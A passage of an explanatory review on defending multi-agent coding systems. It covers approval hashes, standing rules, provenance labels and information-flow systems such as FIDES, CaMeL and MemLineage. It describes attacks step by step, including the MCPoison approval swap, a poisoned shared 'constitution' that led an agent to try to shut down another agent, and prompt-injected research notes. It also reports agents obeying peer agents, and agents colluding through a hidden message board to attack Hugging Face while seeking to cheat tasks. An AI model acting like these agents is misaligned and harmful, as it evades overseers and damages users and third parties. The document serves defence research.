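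The third defence combined two calls into one, so the model no longer ran between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. Lilienthal and Hong measured openings for an attack but didn't try to exploit them, so the figures don't show how often an attacker would succeed. A shorter gap makes an accidental change less likely, but an attacker's program that rewrites a file continuously could still change it within a gap of 0.07 seconds.

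The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) counts only two papers on this problem. The later one found that ten open-source browser agents can plan a click on one version of a page and carry it out on another.

Alice can ensure that the released code is exactly the code the reviewer approved. The reviewer's approval should include the hash of the code it read. When the coder asks for a release, the harness copies the code to a place where no agent can write, hashes the copy, and releases that copy only if its hash matches the one in the approval. Changes made to the original after it is copied don't affect the release.

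### MCPoison: an approval that outlived what it approved

In 2025, the code editor Cursor had a flaw that came from attaching an approval to a name. A Cursor project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Because the file belongs to the project, anyone who can change the project can change the list. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed how an attacker could get around this:

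1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a word.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces its command with one that gives the attacker control of the colleague's machine.
4. Cursor runs the new command every time the colleague opens the project, without asking again.

The researchers, at the security firm Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136*, the flaw's record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and lists high privileges as a condition for the attack. But agents in a team normally have write access to the project, so one that has read a malicious web page could make the change in step 3.

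Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new request for approval. The approval therefore applies to the entry's content, just as a hash in `review.md` ties the reviewer's approval to particular code. The change also adds to the approval requests that NIST warned about.

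Even this doesn't cover everything the user approves. In Check Point's demonstration, the malicious command ran a separate script, `shell.bat`. If a user approves an entry that runs a script in the project, an attacker could presumably change the script without changing the entry.

### When a protected file links to an unprotected one

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent's memory had the same weakness. A researcher who didn't own the agent, Ash, suggested that they write a "constitution" together, with rules for running their Discord server. They put it in a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing text, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the page.

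The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with rules for how agents should behave that day. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash followed the new text and sent another agent a manipulative email, trying to shut it down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link without being told to, so they could have picked up later edits too.

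A hash or signature on Ash's memory file would not have detected any of this, because the file contained the same link throughout. Read-only permissions wouldn't have helped either, since all these measures protect only the link stored in the file and don't cover the text of the linked document.

Ash could have saved a copy of the constitution instead, or saved its hash next to the link so that the harness could check the text against it on each visit. GitHub also gives every revision of a Gist its own address, which always leads to the same text. The package manager npm takes a similar precaution with software downloads. It records a hash for each package and refuses to install a download that doesn't match. The drawback is that legitimate updates no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to review each one and record the new hash. That seems worth the effort for a document that sets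 an agent's rules.

### Getting the old text back

A hash can show that a file has changed, but nobody can recover the old text from it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered from the damage, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In another 29%, repairing the damage took considerable work, such as restoring from backups.

Git keeps earlier versions of files, but not of files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include the most sensitive ones. It stores its history in an ordinary directory called `.git`, which an agent can delete. A copy of the history on a server that the agents can't change is more reliable.

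Restoring an old version can fix a mistake, but it can also bring back a withdrawn approval, so the record has to distinguish the two cases. If Alice wants to return to version 7 of a file that has reached version 9, the harness should save the old text as version 10 and log that she asked for it. Version numbers then only go up, so a reader that finds version 7 on disk knows something is wrong.

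Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between an agent and the real disk and holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. When the agent edits, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original as it was. The agent sees the files as if the change had been made. Only the user can *commit* the changes, which applies them to the real files.

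YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in an append-only journal, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. Going back to a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

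To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One code checker, for example, deleted source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the damage in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the remaining three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of them, a deployment script deleted the source directory after copying it, and Claude treated that as a normal part of deployment.

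Those three changes never reached the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. But the tests used a program in place of a user, so they don't show whether a busy person would notice the changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a large project, a user might miss one deleted file in a list of hundreds of legitimate changes.

YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of user interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

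A proposed edit has to stay off the real disk until the user approves it. Another Cursor flaw from 2025 shows why. SC Media reported Aim Labs' finding that when Cursor's agent proposed an edit to the file listing its MCP servers, it wrote the edit to disk before the user had accepted or rejected it. Cursor ran the new command in the edit even if the user then rejected it. Version 1.3 fixed this too.

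Staging is harder to use when agents work together, because each agent sees its own staged changes but not the others'. Until Alice commits the reviewer's approval, the coder can't read it. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS for single sessions and leave conflicts between agents to systems such as STORM. Alice could let the agents exchange working notes directly and stage only the changes to code, settings and other files that would be hard to replace.

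### Who should check

A signature protects a file only if someone or something checks it. Git can attach a signature to every change, for instance, but by default it also merges unsigned changes. A team benefits from signing only if it sets up its server to reject changes without a valid signature.

The model reading a file is a poor choice for checking its signature. It can't work out from the text whether a signature is valid, because that takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers. It could call a tool to do the arithmetic, but it may fail to do so, or planted text, such as a forged "signature verified" line in the file, may mislead it into treating the check as already done. The model may also take a valid signature as proof that the content is true, as the agent in the test by Louck and colleagues often did.

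The harness can check every protected file before its text reaches the model. It should treat a missing signature as a failure, since otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature. It also has to know which key to expect for each file, because the researcher may have its own key, and a valid signature from the researcher doesn't show that the reviewer approved `review.md`. The signed data should include the file's path and version as well as its text, so that nobody can present an approval for one project as an approval for another.

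When a check fails, the harness should withhold the text from the model. A warning placed above the text would leave the decision to the model, and in tests by Liao and colleagues, models still gave some weight to statements marked as untrusted.

The harness should check on each read and again when the coder calls the release tool, because the file may change after it is read. Before the release, the harness confirms that the approval has the reviewer's signature, is the latest version in the log, and contains a hash that matches the copy of the code about to go out. If any of these checks fails, the harness refuses the call and tells Alice which one failed.

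## Authority: why a genuine, unaltered file can still be unsafe to act on

The harness can check who wrote a file and whether anyone has changed it, but a file can pass both checks and still lead the coder to do harm. Suppose Alice asks the researcher how to add card payments to the project. The researcher opens an attacker's web page, which claims that a popular payments library now requires developers to run a new set-up script. The researcher summarises the page accurately in `notes.md` and includes the command that downloads and runs the script. The harness logs the write under the researcher's own run, signs the text and records its hash. The coder reads the note and runs the command, and the script sends Alice's passwords to the attacker.

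| Property | What could establish it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The named agent wrote the text | The harness's log or signature | Holds |
| The text is unaltered | A hash that the agents can't change | Holds |
| The text is true | An independent source, such as the library's own documentation | Fails |
| The text may direct the reader | A rule from Alice about who may tell the coder to do what | Fails |

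The last property is *authority*, meaning what the writer of a text has the right to make its reader do. It is separate from truth. If Alice orders a release because she wrongly believes the tests passed, her order still has authority. If the researcher writes "release 7 is ready, send it out", the first half may be true, but the researcher has no right to order a release.

The summary also makes the attack harder to notice, because the coder never sees the page's unfamiliar address or its odd demand for urgency. The researcher has in effect made the attacker's text look legitimate, without lying or breaking a rule. A more careful summary would have been worse, because it would have copied the command more exactly.

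### Where the argument for trusting the note fails

If the coder had to justify running the command, it might argue like this:

1. The researcher wrote this note.
2. Nobody has changed the note since.
3. The researcher is trusted.
4. A reader may act on whatever a trusted agent writes.
5. Therefore, the coder may act on this note.

The harness can prove the first two premises, but the argument fails because "trusted" can mean two things. If it means that Alice trusts the researcher to report accurately what it reads, premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false. An accurate report of a false page contains false statements, and reporting accurately doesn't give an agent the right to give orders. If "trusted" means that Alice lets the researcher decide which commands the coder runs, premise 4 is true but premise 3 is false, because Alice never gave the researcher that right.

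In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the harness has shown at most that the researcher says *s*. To treat *s* as Alice's instruction, the coder also needs a rule that the researcher speaks for Alice on such matters. In this case, the researcher reported only that a web page says *s*. Louck and colleagues point to DKAL, a language for writing authorisation rules, in which a principal that hears a claim learns only that the speaker made it and needs a further rule to believe it.

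Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction with two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where content came from. They argue that a system should consult both at each tool call. The researcher appears in the first graph because Alice gave it a job. The web page appears only in the second, so it has no authority to pass on.

### Hardy's compiler

The coder is a confused deputy, like the coding agents that Kaplan tricked into weakening each other's settings. The term comes from an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

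Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

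The compiler had the user's authority to write the debugging output and the operators' authority to write the statistics. But when it tried to open a file, it had no way to indicate which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all file names in SYSX, because some users had good reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it a capability for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct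 the debugging output there.

The coder also has two sources of authority but one set of permissions. Alice's request authorises it to change the code and run commands, while the researcher's note authorises very little. Both reach the model as text, and any command the model produces runs with Alice's permissions. The attacker can't run anything on her machine directly, but only needs to get a command into the note, just as the Tymshare user only needed to supply a file name.

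Capabilities are harder to apply to a model than to a compiler. Hardy could identify the lines of the compiler that wrote statistics and the lines that wrote debugging output, and give each a different capability. A model has no such lines, and the harness can't reliably tell which sentence in the context window led to a tool call. Alice can instead separate the work, so that one run reads `notes.md` and drafts the code changes with tools for editing files in `src/` but no shell or network access. The planted command would then fail because the run has no tool to execute it. The run could still write bad code based on a false note, because Alice gave it permission to edit code.

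### How readily agents obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would install a program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The command came in the user's own prompt, in hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent. In the last case, the first agent read the poisoned document but could not use the command line, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

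| How the command arrived | Models that installed the program at least once |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models refused the command when it came from a document, and one of the Llama models also refused it when it came from the user. All three ran it when another agent asked, even though that agent sent only the command, with no argument for running it. The user got a correct answer to the original question and saw no sign of the attack.

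Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people. Their results are consistent with that, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. They counted a model as vulnerable if it failed once in up to 18 attempts, which pushes every figure towards 100%. The success rate of the most effective single prompt is more informative. It was 77.8% through documents and 100% through another agent. More importantly, the second agent's only job was to execute instructions from the first. A model in that role may run a command because it has been told to run commands, whoever sends them. A better test would keep the role, tools and wording the same and change only the sender.

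Their follow-up suggests that the tools matter as much as the sender. They gave three of the models a tool that could only run `ping`, a program that checks whether another computer responds. An attacker can still abuse such a tool by adding a second command after the computer's address. The models included the second command when the malicious text came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent, because the second agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. With a different tool, which had a legitimate option for running other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three models.

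All 18 models are now more than a year old. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested newer ones by planting malicious instructions in the material agents read for various tasks, including legal work. With each model running in its own company's software, attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. An open model, OSS-120B, had a fairly low rate of 30.9%, but partly because it lost track of long material and missed the planted text, so a low rate doesn't always mean good judgement. Because the tests didn't cover requests from other agents, they can't settle whether newer models are still less cautious about those requests. They do show that a 2025 finding about "all models" is a poor guide to any particular model in 2026.

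Agents may also check a colleague less as its record improves. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured this and found that only the more capable models developed strong trust in a reliable peer. Several failures close together caused much more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out, and some models became suspicious of agents that had never failed. These results come from one simplified simulation, but if they hold more widely, the coder would check the researcher least just after a long run of good summaries, which is when an attacker would most want to plant a bad one.

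One proposed defence would encourage this. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) adds a table to each agent's instructions that scores the other agents from 0 to 1 by how often they have been right. The agent has to rank its peers and give the highest-scoring ones the most influence. That makes sense when one agent keeps giving wrong answers, but it would do harm in Alice's project. The researcher has earned a high score by summarising hundreds of honest pages, and the attacker's page would get the same score.

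The largest known case outside a planned experiment on trust happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and no one had given any of them the right to direct the others. The agents found they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

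OpenAI's technical report lists messages from other agents among the causes, because they led models to deviate from their goals. It also lists impossible tasks and the models' persistence. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents were therefore already looking for a way to cheat when they found the notes. Messages from strangers can influence hundreds of agents, as they did here, but it is unclear how many agents would have gone along if their own tasks had been solvable.

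### Standing: who may say what about whom

In the package test by Louck and colleagues, a real publisher used its own listing to make a false claim about a rival package. The claim contained no instruction. In one case, the agent believed the claim even though the rival had a release fourteen months newer and 69 times as many weekly downloads.

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences and found that none would stop this. Some check whether the text came from a permitted source, which it did. Others look for text that improperly influences the decision, but package descriptions are supposed to influence which package an agent picks. Others check whether the action serves the user's goal, and the user did want a package. Louck and colleagues argue that a defence should check whether the speaker was entitled to make that claim about that subject, an entitlement they call *standing*.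 A publisher has standing to describe its own package, but not to announce that a competitor's is dead.

Suppose *s* is the speaker, *u* the subject of the claim, *p* the kind of claim and *v* what it asserts. AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of principals that the platform has chosen to make claims of that kind about others. Then:

ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) is true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise.

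The check's answer does not depend on *v*, so it can reject a claim without establishing whether the claim is false. This is useful because a package registry records who published each listing, but not whether a project's maintainers have abandoned it.

A simpler fix would be to tell the agent who is speaking and let it judge. Louck and colleagues tried several versions on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

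| Treatment of the false claim | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 |
| Also warned that claims about other packages are unchecked | 51 of 72 |
| Marked the sentence itself as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 |
| Removed the sentence | 0 of 72 |

When the publisher was named, the agent often repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as if the claim were a fact. In the three attacks that still succeeded despite the marking, the agent mistook the mark for a warning from the registry about the honest package.

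In a larger comparison, removing the sentence only when the speaker lacked standing to make the claim stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 ordinary choices. On thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, and 44 of those 426 attacks still succeeded after the sentence was removed. Some of the 44 may have nothing to do with the claim, because the models still chose the attacker's package in 28 cases with the whole description removed. Louck and colleagues had predicted that attacks would survive on at most one model, but attacks survived on seven.

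The rule would also suit a shared directory. The researcher has standing to report what a page contains, the reviewer to approve a release, and the test program to report that the tests passed. Only Alice has standing to make the coder run a new script. Louck and colleagues tested factual claims, not instructions, so applying the rule to instructions extends their idea. The harness can do this because it already has a record of each writer and a list from Alice of who may decide what.

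A rule based on standing admits a publisher's lies about its own package. It can also delete true warnings. If one developer discovers a security hole in another's package, the rule deletes the warning unless the platform has given that developer, or someone who will repeat the warning, authority to make such claims. The software also has to work out from ordinary prose who is making a claim and what it is about. Louck and colleagues used language models for this, and two of the models flagged honest listings at similar rates but mostly flagged different ones.

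A summary can also launder a claim by hiding its original source. A registry records who published each listing, but the harness records only that the researcher wrote `notes.md`. If the coder's software attributes everything in that file to the researcher, it gives the attacker's claim about the payments library the researcher's authority. The rule works on summaries only if the system keeps a record of where their claims came from.

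### Checking the content, whoever sent it

The alternative is to ignore the sender and check the text itself. The laundered note strongly supports this, because nothing was wrong with its sender. Lupinacci and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should treat every model in a system as potentially untrusted software.

Checking a claim in a file works well when evidence outside the file can confirm or refute it. To check a claim that the tests passed, the harness can run them again. To check a claim that a library needs a set-up script, the coder can look in the library's official documentation. RAGShield, a defence that Louck and colleagues discuss, compares figures in official documents with independent publications, so it can catch an insider with valid credentials who submits a false number.

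But no source reports whether a maintainer has quietly lost interest in a project, which is why Louck and colleagues turned to standing. Checking also takes time, and a researcher is useful largely because the coder doesn't have to read every page again. And checking the facts can't give the researcher's instruction to "send it out" any authority.

A model that checks text can be misled by that text, even when no attacker is involved. Louck and colleagues used a model to find the sentence to remove, but when they showed it a package listing together with the agent's task, it began carrying out the task. They then marked off the material and told the model to disregard the task, but in 6 of 28 removals it deleted the user's own criterion for choosing. They fixed the problem by moving the task out of the material.

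It makes sense for Alice to have instructions judged by their author's standing and facts by checks on their content. The coder should never run a command just because it appears in `notes.md`, however accurate the researcher has been. It can use facts from the note, such as the name of a library, but the harness should check the important ones before they lead to a sensitive action. For example, the harness could let the coder install only libraries on a list that Alice has approved. Approving each addition would be little work for a project that adds a few libraries a month.

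### Training models to distrust their peers

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned new training environments to teach its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside sanctioned channels, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI describes the aim as making agents robust "over non-verified channels".

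Training can probably affect unauthorised communication between agents, because it has already made it worse. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes they generalised from this and began to look for other agents even when the tool was switched off. Some left notes in shared infrastructure, others found the notes and replied, and the training rewarded this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

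OpenAI's plan includes no figure for how well the new training works. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the harness and instructions used in its products. That reduction came from the software and instructions around the model, not the new training, and the tests measured attacks on infrastructure rather than obedience to other agents.

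Training against planted instructions may also do little about planted facts. Louck and colleagues discuss SecAlign, which trains a model to follow its user's instruction over one hidden in the data. Their false claim about a rival package isn't an instruction, so a model trained this way can still believe it. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package in 72 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested planted instructions, and an earlier Claude model did far better than earlier GPT models. Resisting planted instructions and doubting false claims may therefore be separate skills, but this is weak evidence because the model versions and tasks differ.

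A model trained to distrust unofficial channels also has to recognise which channel a message came through. This was easy in principle in OpenAI's tests, because the agents had no official channel and any message from another agent was suspect. It is harder in Alice's project, where agents are supposed to read each other's files and both official messages and imitations reach the model as the same kind of text. The harness can help by adding its own label to real messages, as Claude Code does with its mailboxes, provided the model doesn't mistake a forged label for a real one.

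Even perfect recognition wouldn't have protected the coder from the payments note. The note came from the researcher, through the directory that Alice set up for the purpose, so a model trained only to distrust other channels would have no reason to reject it.

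## Provenance: carrying origin and authority along with the text

The harness recorded that the researcher wrote `notes.md`, but not that the command in it came from a stranger's web page. *Provenance* is the record of where data came from and which steps and agents it passed through. If the harness keeps this record and checks it before every sensitive action, it can refuse to run the command even though the note is genuine and unaltered.

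### The least trusted source sets the limit

The harness labels each piece of text with its source when the text arrives. When an agent writes new text, the harness gives that text the labels of everything that went into it. Before a sensitive action, the harness checks the labels on the text that led to the action and refuses if any source lacks the authority for it.

A text therefore has at most the authority of its least trusted source. If *a*(*x*) is the authority of *x*, and an agent makes text *c* from sources *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

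a(c) ≤ min(a(p₁), ..., a(pₙ))

Suppose text with authority 1 may cause a new script to run and text with authority 0 may not. The rule applies to the payments note as follows:

1. Alice asks the researcher how to add card payments. Her request has authority 1.
2. The researcher opens the attacker's page. The harness labels the page "external" and gives it authority 0.
3. The researcher writes its summary. The summary draws on Alice's request and the page, so its authority is min(1, 0) = 0, however the researcher words it.
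4. The coder opens `notes.md`. Its context window now holds text with authority 0, so any tool call it makes also has authority 0.
5. The coder tries to run the set-up script. The harness refuses, and can tell Alice which page the command came from.

The harness doesn't need to detect that the script is malicious. The rule resembles Biba's more flexible policy, in which a program's level drops to the lowest level it has read, but here the label also stays with the text after the run ends. A new run of the coder that hasn't opened the note starts again with authority 1.

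This approach is a form of *information-flow control*, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, says the aim for agents is to prevent untrusted data from having unauthorised influence on tool calls, memory and other actions that change something.

### FIDES and CaMeL: labels within one run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. The team first tried a simple version that keeps one label for the whole conversation and lowers it as soon as a tool returns untrusted text. If a user asks that agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the harness blocks the message, because the agent has just read emails that anyone could have written.

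FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the context window. It stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass that name to the Slack tool, and the harness fills in the text. Whether to send a message, and to whom, then depends only on the user's request. If the user wants a summary, a separate model with no tools writes it, and FIDES puts the result in another variable.

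CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) fixes the whole plan in advance. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model sees the user's request but no outside text, and it writes a Python program that sets out every tool call. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A malicious web page can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

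Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. 152 planted attacks succeeded without label checks, and none succeeded with them, in either FIDES or the simple version. When they turned off the checks but still hid the text in variables, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model could still retrieve the hidden text and act on it. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking.

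| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policy allowed most of its tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text. The simple version therefore lost nothing, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the other failures were correct refusals. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the labels are meant to prevent.

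GPT-4o and o1 are now old, and CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on professional tasks that several agents shared. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Choi and colleagues had measured a drop of 50 points with strict tracking. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Peters-Gill and colleagues set no rules about which data could go into which tool. Their figure therefore covers the effect of fixing the plan in advance, but not of checking the data as well.

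### MemLineage: labels that outlast the run

FIDES keeps its labels for one run, but notes in a shared store may last for months. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a memory store that keeps a signed history with every entry.

An entry holds the text, an identifier, the writer, the time and a random number that makes the entry unique. It also holds hashes of the original data and of the writer's context, a trust level, a list of *parents* (the earlier entries that went into it), and a weight for each parent. The trust levels run from 0 to 3, and higher means less safe:

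- 0: trusted
- 1: derived from trusted entries
- 2: derived from untrusted entries
- 3: external

In MemLineage, each writer (a user, an agent or a tool) has its own pair of keys. The host program that runs the agent keeps the list of public keys and can also hold the agent's private key. The signature covers every other field, including the trust level. MemLineage assumes that attackers can't read the private keys or tamper with the host.

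The system works as follows:

1. When an agent retrieves entries from memory, MemLineage remembers which ones.
2. When the agent then writes a new entry, those become its parents. MemLineage gives each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text, and ignores any parent whose weight isn't above a threshold *τ*. The new entry gets the worst trust level among the rest:

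   trust(c) = max of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

3. MemLineage signs the entry with the writer's key and adds it to a log. Deleting an entry adds a record of the deletion and leaves the original log record in place.
4. When an agent retrieves the entry later, MemLineage checks the signature and the log, drops the entry if either check fails, and otherwise puts tags around the text that give its trust level.
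5. Before a sensitive tool runs, a gate reads the tags on the entries that the call's arguments draw on. It also applies a rule to each important argument. A trusted bill may supply the recipient of a payment, for example, but a to-do item from outside may not.

If a call fails the check, the gate can refuse it, ask the user, replace the bad value with one from a trusted source, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again. The gate is ordinary software, but it finds the tags by searching the prompt, so MemLineage must keep convincing fake tags out of entries.

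Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a store that only signs its entries, using three scripted attacks.

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry from a registered writer | Outside text that the agent has summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

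The last column covers the payments note, where the agent signs its own summary and the signature is genuine. The success rates Ouyang and Hou report are all 0 or 1 because they scripted both the agent and the attacker. The table therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often the attack would succeed against a real model.

The tests of MemLineage with real models were small. An agent summarised an outside document in one session and read the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model did, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

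MemLineage did not wrongly refuse anything in four scripted harmless tasks. A harder test had 13 actions, such as payments and emails, with both trusted and untrusted text in the context. A gate that refused whenever any untrusted text was present blocked all 13. Checking the source of each argument instead allowed 9 of them and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

The gate could let some of those actions go ahead only by replacing the attacker's value with a trusted one. In a related test, an agent set up to be gullible attempted six banking tasks. The attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with MemLineage. When the gate could replace bad values, the agent also completed four of the six tasks, compared with two without any defence. But the correct payee and amount came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for a source such as a bank's invoice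 records. Alice would have to connect a real source before her agents could benefit from these replacements.

Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the hundreds of milliseconds that a call to a large model takes. These times exclude computing the weights, which can require an extra model call for every write.

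### Which sources influenced the text?

The weights are an attempt to identify which inputs shaped the output. This is the hardest step in all these systems because a model mixes everything in its context window, and the harness can observe only what goes in and what comes out.

The cautious approach is to count every input as an influence on the output. FIDES does this for everything that enters its planning model's context, and MemLineage does it in its simplest setting, where every parent has a weight of 1. The harness then accounts for every influence it detected entering the context window, but it also marks text as untrusted when that text had nothing to do with the bad source. If the researcher opens the attacker's page and later summarises one of Alice's own documents in the same run, that summary is marked as untrusted too.

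An alternative is to remove one source, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This can fail when sources overlap. If two planted pages recommend the same script, removing only one doesn't change the output, so each looks harmless. Liao and colleagues also found that an untrusted note could have no visible effect until a better source went missing, so a source that passes the test may still influence the agent later.

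MemLineage can have a second model judge how much each parent influenced the new text. Ouyang and Hou worked out what happens if the judge becomes less sure with each summary of a summary. In their example, the weight at step *k* is:

w(k) = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

With a threshold of 0.3, the first summary of an outside page has a weight of 0.9 and keeps its untrusted label. The third summary has a weight of about 0.44 and also keeps the label. At the fifth, the weight is about 0.22, so MemLineage ignores the parent and, with no parent left above the threshold, treats the entry as trusted. Raising the threshold therefore makes the store less safe, and a setting that works for one summary can fail for five. These weights come from a script, not a real judge. A real judge reads the attacker's text, which could mislead it, so an attacker might not need five summaries.

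A developer can configure MemLineage to refuse sensitive actions that are based on entries with no known parents. In the scripted tests, this setting closed the gap that opened when an agent wrote a note without declaring its source. It also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved a direct instruction that naturally had no parents.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs, after a run has finished, how text moved through the agent. On its developers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it detected 93.5% of the real flows from a source to an action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for FIDES, though FIDES was built to block actions, not to explain them afterwards. That accuracy would be very useful for investigating an incident. Missing 6.5% of flows is more worrying for a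 gate that has to block actions before they happen, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

The most convincing attempt changes the model's input. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that picks out the messages that seem to have influenced a response, then has the model generate a new response from those messages alone. Even if the method misjudged which messages mattered, the model produced the new response without the others, so a label based on the chosen messages is much better justified. An attacker could still affect which messages the method picks. Alice can get much of the same benefit more simply by starting a new run for each task and giving it only the files it needs.

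### Authority bound to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a gate shouldn't rely on estimates of influence at all. Louck, who also worked on the test with the two software packages, calls a defence *malleable* if an attacker can raise a text's authority by transforming it. If *D*(*x*) is the authority that a defence gives to item *x*, the defence is malleable when some transformation *t* available to the attacker gives:

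D(t(x)) > D(x)

An agent's own summary can do this, as in the payments note. So can a trusted tool that repeats text the attacker fed into it, or several planted pages that appear to confirm each other.

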